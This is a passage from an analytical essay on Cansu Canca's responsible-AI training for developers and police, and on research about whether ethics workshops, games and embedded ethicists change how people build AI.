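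Police chiefs need to do more than train people, as the experience with body-worn cameras shows. According to INTERPOL and UNICRI, many officers refused to switch the cameras on because they thought the only purpose was to expose them to public scrutiny. Police forces and legislatures responded with rules, laws, financial incentives and discipline. Officers who resist an AI safeguard may likewise already understand it, and a course would not change their reasons for resisting.

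It is hard to establish how much of the toolkit is Canca's work. Northeastern University says that the toolkit draws largely on her work. Her biography at AI Ethics Lab describes her only as an expert consultant to the United Nations who worked on it with UNICRI and INTERPOL. UNICRI says that its own AI centre and INTERPOL's innovation centre developed the toolkit, and that a group of experts from several disciplines had met regularly since November 2020 to comment on it. The writer of a post on DataEthics.eu was also a consultant. The overlap with Canca's 2020 article is good evidence that her ideas influenced the principles, but it doesn't show who wrote the workbook or the advice to chiefs.

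According to Northeastern, by December 2025 thousands of officers had trained with the toolkit and Canca had led a session for 60 American police chiefs. More executive training was due in five countries. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) described a newer project, AI-POL, which promotes practical, rights-based rules for police use of AI.

### Students and universities

There is no record of Canca teaching a degree course at Northeastern. The university offers one called "Responsible AI", but its syllabus, *PHIL5110*, names the philosopher Vance Ricks as the instructor. Ricks's students spend seven weeks studying ethics, governance and regulation, with ungraded exercises in logic. Half of their grade comes from writing either a responsible AI handbook or a case study that analyses the values in a design.

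Ricks also belongs to Northeastern's Value Analysis in Design team, along with John Basl, Katie Creel, Meica Magnani and Yafeng Wang. The team runs the university's embedded ethics teaching. Basl, Creel and colleagues explain in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (2025) that Northeastern students first take an introductory course on the ethics of technology, then study ethics modules in their technical courses. Philosophers and computer scientists usually write such modules together. After a successful pilot, the two departments jointly hired two permanent teachers for this work.

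One module, in an advanced course on data mining and machine learning, deals with the problem that Canca says companies bring her. Students compare philosophical accounts of fairness and then study the trade-offs between ways of measuring it. Basl and colleagues write that many computer scientists would like a procedure for choosing the right measure but can see why they won't get one soon. Canca would have a developer call an ethicist at that point. The Northeastern team has future developers practise the reasoning themselves, and some of them will later work at companies that don't have an ethicist.

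Canca meets students through the Practice's workshop series, which she hosts. Northeastern University's *RAI Workshop Series* describes small gatherings in Boston that have brought together students, academics, entrepreneurs and people from non-profit organisations. On 19 February 2026, a guest who had built responsible AI measures and tools at Twitter and the US Census Bureau was to speak about turning principles into practice, with Christo Wilson as commentator. Canca organises a discussion at these sessions rather than teaching and grading a class.

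She discussed the role of universities in a keynote for school and university educators on 8 May 2026. In the abstract, published in AI Ethics Lab's *AIxEd Leadership Summit*, she criticises universities for being "remarkably slow" to adopt meaningful responsible AI practices, although they have the expertise, develop AI systems themselves and train the people who will shape how others use them. She proposes better governance of the AI that universities use in teaching, research and administration. Ethics modules like Northeastern's would not answer that criticism, because they change what students learn but not which AI systems the university chooses.

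## Does this kind of training work?

No published study appears to examine what people learn from the Mapping or the Box, or whether either changes what they build. AI Ethics Lab describes the Mapping's aims and formats, and the Box's manual has a worked example based on an invented case, but the Lab gives no results for either. The public descriptions of Canca's courses at Northeastern also include no results.

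Those descriptions are good evidence of what Canca teaches, and the attendance figures show that people, or their employers, want it. Neither can show that a developer who played the Mapping in 2018 later noticed a problem that an untrained colleague would have missed. People who choose a course on AI ethics may already be unusually alert to such problems, and an officer whose police force sends them on one may learn the vocabulary without changing how they work. In a fair test, researchers would give trained and untrained developers the plans for a product such as the health coach, then compare which problems each group flagged and which they would take to an ethicist. The researchers would also have to observe the developers later at work.

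Few people in the field have run tests like that. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The evidence on comparable training therefore consists mostly of what participants and facilitators say about it.

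### Evidence from similar courses

The largest reported gains come from *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a study of group training in which people and AI agents role-play and discuss ethical problems in technology design. In surveys taken before and after the training, participants' scores rose for both awareness of ethical issues (Cohen's d = 1.43) and reasoning about consequences (d = 1.28), and almost all the changes were increases. Cohen's d compares a change with the spread of scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

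This is encouraging for the Mapping, in which people also work through a case together. But people who have just spent a session on ethics know what answers the researchers hope for, and a survey score doesn't show what they would notice during a busy project. One participant said that just having the chance to discuss ethics raised their awareness. If that is typical, an ordinary conversation might raise awareness nearly as much as a carefully designed game.

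Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could recognise ethical problems and speak up about them (standardised coefficient 0.30, adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and student status). They were also slightly more inclined towards "techno-solutionism" (0.17), which includes the view that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset.

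The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference, since confident people may be more likely to take them. The second result still matters for Canca, because Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may teach students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles with technical solutions, and she calls her own approach "puzzle-solving". Her image search case discourages that view, because no single value settles what the results should look like. Participants could miss that lesson in a short session that moves too quickly to the technical fix.

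*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes eleven pilot sessions of a new training framework, including one in Serbia for 15 AI researchers and engineers, who discussed ethical dilemmas as a warm-up and then practised building ethics into a design. The organisers watched how participants understood the tasks, where they got stuck, and whether the order of exercises helped them get from spotting a concern to acting on it. Such observations are useful for improving a course, and AI Ethics Lab could easily make them for the Mapping too, but they don't measure whether anyone became better at the job.

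There is much stronger evidence that developers need to learn more about responsible AI. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training for it. In one, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, the same mistake the imaginary team makes in the Box's hiring example. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A first responder who had worked through the hiring case might avoid the first error. Avoiding the second also requires some statistics, which Canca's online course introduces but the Box doesn't.

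Awareness has meanwhile been rising for other reasons. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. More recent participants usually had, and they often credited company policy or regulation. A study comparing Canca's early students with the same people today would have to account for this rise. The rise also suggests that her training should now spend less time persuading developers that ethical problems exist and more on what to do about them.

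### Why engineers trust or dismiss a session

The most detailed account of workshops like Canca's comes from Google. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops that they and others ran for the company's engineering and product teams between 2019 and 2025. About 1,000 people took part.

A workshop usually lasts one or two days. Beforehand, the facilitators talk to someone on the team and write a story about the team's technology, set in the future. Participants play the people it might affect, such as users, regulators or someone trying to misuse it. They then discuss which values are at stake and who is responsible for what, and finish by writing commitments that can go into the team's ordinary planning documents.

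Lange and colleagues argue that such a session works only if engineers have "epistemic trust" in it, meaning they find the content and facilitators credible, relevant and useful. They identify five conditions for this trust and 23 ways to lose it. The table gives some examples.

| Condition | How sessions went wrong | What the facilitators recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Talk about fairness never reached a technical decision, or the story was too remote from the team's work | Write the story around the team's own project |
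| Inclusivity | Senior people dominated, or everyone agreed too quickly | Collect written answers before anyone speaks, and invite dissent |
| Agency | Facilitators lectured, or participants left the problem to managers and lawyers | Ask questions and treat the team as responsible for its decisions |
| Authority | A facilitator got the technology wrong, or used words like "deontology" | Pair people with technical and ethical expertise, and use plain language |
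| Alignment | Ethics looked like an obstacle to a launch, or the conclusions had no place in the team's plans | Put commitments into existing project documents |

Some of the resistance in the workshops came from participants' earlier training. In one workshop, an engineer declared that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators meant to impose outside rules. The facilitators later learned that the team had sat through abstract corporate training. The mood improved once they explained that the session was for the team to explore its own choices. In another workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the system's architecture, and several engineers visibly withdrew. The team rejoined the discussion after a colleague who knew the technology admitted the mistake and showed that the ethical point still held.

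Lange and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts come from the people who designed and ran the programme. They did not formally measure outcomes, and they call their conclusions "practitioner hypotheses". All the workshops took place in one company, and teams volunteered, so the most resistant engineers probably stayed away. A police force or company that makes training compulsory is likely to meet more resistance.

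Even so, much of this should carry over to the Mapping, since it is also a structured group exercise led by facilitators. The facilitators at Google consistently said that what mattered most was how well the story fit the team's project. The public Mapping session advertised on Meetup used Google's image search, a product few participants worked on. It could teach a method, but a team would still have to work out how to apply it to its own system. This finding supports AI Ethics Lab's promise to customise training for clients. Some senior engineers at Google also thought role-play was silly, though one willing participant was usually enough to bring the others round. A game played on the floor could meet the same reaction.

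Workshops at Google that put specific commitments into a team's planning documents showed signs of lasting attention, while those that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace". The Box does less well by this standard because it leaves a team with a set of slider positions rather than written commitments. The INTERPOL and UNICRI workbook, with its written reasons and signed decision, comes closer to what worked at Google.

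From the outside, one of the failures in the table can look like what Canca recommends. Engineers at Google sometimes avoided a question by calling it a matter for the policy or legal team, and Canca wants developers to pass hard questions to an ethicist. The difference is how much work the developer has done first. A first responder should be able to say what the conflict is, who could be hurt and which easy solutions have already failed.

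### Do games and checklists make it easier to object?

A developer who sees a problem may still feel unable to mention it. In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues investigated what gives people a "license to critique" at work. They recruited 16 people in four groups, three of them teams from two technology and media companies and the fourth a group of activists. Each group spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players match an automated technology with a random user or event and discuss the harm that might follow. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game compared with their usual discussions.

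The company staff described many limits on what they could say at work. One, who had been told she was too negative, was saving her disagreements for what mattered most. Another had seen colleagues raise the climate impact of large language models without result. People usually dismissed a colleague's concern as out of scope rather than wrong, which ended the conversation without anyone having to address the concern. Internal ethics tools could have a similar effect, because they contained only narrow questions about a particular system. Some staff also held back when a manager was in the room, although one team that played with its manager said it could speak freely.

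The game broadened what players discussed. The card "Random Crashes" prompted one man to tell his teammates for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. But players felt free to speak partly because what they said had no consequences, and they doubted that the discussion would affect real products. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly, and may be more useful for helping people find coworkers who share their concerns.

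That was a small study of people who already discussed AI ethics with their teams, and it records how they worked before 2025. Its main lesson for Canca is that choosing a case involves a trade-off. People can criticise Google's image search without offending anyone they work for, which makes it a good first exercise. A case based on their own product is more relevant, but then they have to contend with the deadline, their boss and the fear of making the project look bad. The workshops at Google tried to keep some of both advantages, relevance and freedom to criticise, by setting the team's product in an imagined future. Canca could start with somebody else's product and then apply the same method to the team's own.

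The Box may also define what counts as a legitimate concern. Its principles include "impact" and the distribution of burdens and benefits, which are broad enough to cover lost jobs or energy use. It has no principle for deciding whether the company should build the product at all or refuse certain customers. Canca leaves those questions to company policy, which can at least address them. In a company without such a policy, a developer who raised such a question would probably hear that it was out of scope.

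### Months of work or occasional modules?

One challenge to short courses comes from Canca's own institute. Daniel Tigard was a research scientist and AI ethicist there in February 2025, when he gave a talk on embedded ethics (Northeastern University, *Embedded Ethics in Theory and Practice*, 2025). *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (Tigard, 2025), published that July, argues that ethicists should work with developers and users "often for months, not days or even weeks". It says this lets ethicists learn the organisation's goals and constraints, while staff learn how their choices affect other people. It also argues that occasional ethics modules and outside reviews can't integrate ethics as deeply.

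The article doesn't name Canca or attack her courses. Tigard accepts that some engagements, such as executive education, have to be short, and wants developers themselves to become sensitive to ethical problems. But the argument does count against buying only a workshop. Someone who spends a day with a team can discuss only the decisions it remembers to mention, while an ethicist who stays for months can be there when the team picks its data or changes its measure of success, which is when Canca thinks most of the problems arise.

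Tigard offers no measurements, but researchers have studied a similar practice. In Socio-Technical Integration Research, a social scientist or humanist typically spends weeks or months in a laboratory and regularly questions the scientists about their decisions. According to Lange and colleagues, studies of the method have documented changes in what the scientists considered and did. This evidence is better than what exists for most workshops because it concerns people's actual work. Lange and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Flipse and van de Loo that found observable changes over a much shorter period, given a suitable framework. Long engagements therefore have the better record, but months may not always be necessary.

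Canca's model addresses Tigard's objection by pairing training with ethicists who work on projects, as it always has and as AI Ethics Lab's *PiE Model* still does. Training also helps with a problem that embedding ethicists can create. Tigard quotes a workshop participant who warned that when a company hands ethics to specialists, everyone else can decide that they "don't need to know about that stuff". An employee similarly told Widder and colleagues that other people on the project dealt with ethics. A trained developer has less excuse to think so, and can make better use of the ethicist's time. But this combination answers Tigard only for clients who buy the whole package, because the Lab and Northeastern also offer training separately, and someone who takes only the online course doesn't get an ethicist to work with.

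Companies would also need people who can do the embedded work, and the role is still unsettled. On 20 June 2025, six years after telling developers to call an expert, Canca hosted a one-hour workshop in Boston, open to people from all backgrounds, on who embedded ethicists are, where they come from, what training they need and what they do once they join a team. According to Northeastern University's invitation, *Who Are Embedded Ethicists?* (2025), the workshop would also examine the tensions that arise when ethicists work alongside developers. Participants whom Tigard quotes wanted ethics to be a core part of development and wanted to start from a team's own goals and concrete situation. These aims are sensible, but they don't yet define what an embedded ethicist should know or do.

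### What if developers lack the power to act?

Training and embedded ethicists can both fail if the company doesn't want to hear about ethical problems. More than 120 of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The teams doing this work were short of staff and had to fit their checks into schedules that product groups had set. Managers often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worse at start-ups because many were struggling to survive.

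In Padiyath and colleagues' survey, people who had taken an ethics course were more likely to believe that workplaces respond when employees raise ethical concerns (a coefficient of 0.27). Among the 132 respondents in the analysis of how people reacted to ethical problems at work, those who held this belief more strongly were more likely to have acted. The researchers can't tell which came first. If courses do create the belief, they may encourage people to speak up, but a developer whose employer punishes criticism would be better off with an accurate view of the risk.

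Canca answers that leaders must back the work, since without them it won't "stick". She therefore teaches executives, and the Lab offers its model to leaders and investors as well as to the people who build AI. She is right, but leaders have the most to lose from a delayed launch, so they need a reason to agree. Canca often gives them a commercial one. So do many of the practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, who talk to their bosses about customer trust and future legal costs. According to several of those studies, companies persuaded this way may do only what is good for their image.

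Regulation is a more dependable reason, because a company can't drop it when the market changes, and practitioners report that it helps them get money and support. Some researchers also want employees to have a way to take concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, which Canca's three-part model doesn't include. Lange and colleagues, writing from inside Google, say that no workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values. A course can teach developers how to make a strong case to a manager, but it should also tell them that the manager may still refuse.

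### Who is the first responder when AI writes most of the code?

Neither Canca's 2019 article nor any of these studies addresses this question, but her argument for training developers now depends on the answer. She chose developers because they build the system and so can often see problems first. That reason is weaker when an AI agent writes the code and the developer only gives it instructions.

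The developer who gives those instructions is still the obvious candidate, but directing an agent differs from writing code. In the Box's hiring example, a developer who prepares the firm's old records by hand has a good chance of noticing how few women it promoted. A developer who asks an AI agent for a tool that ranks CVs may never open those records. The agent may choose which records to use and which details of a CV to count, and the developer may see only a working program and a summary.

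An AI agent could flag an ethical problem itself, and *Ethics Training Agents* already has AI agents taking part in ethical discussions. But a warning is only useful if it reaches someone who can judge it and has the authority to stop the work, so a company would still need a human first responder. That may be the engineer who reviews the agent's work, or a product manager who has never written code but now gives the agent instructions. Either would need training in how to find out which choices the agent made without being asked and decide which of them a person should make again, a skill Canca had little reason to teach in 2019.
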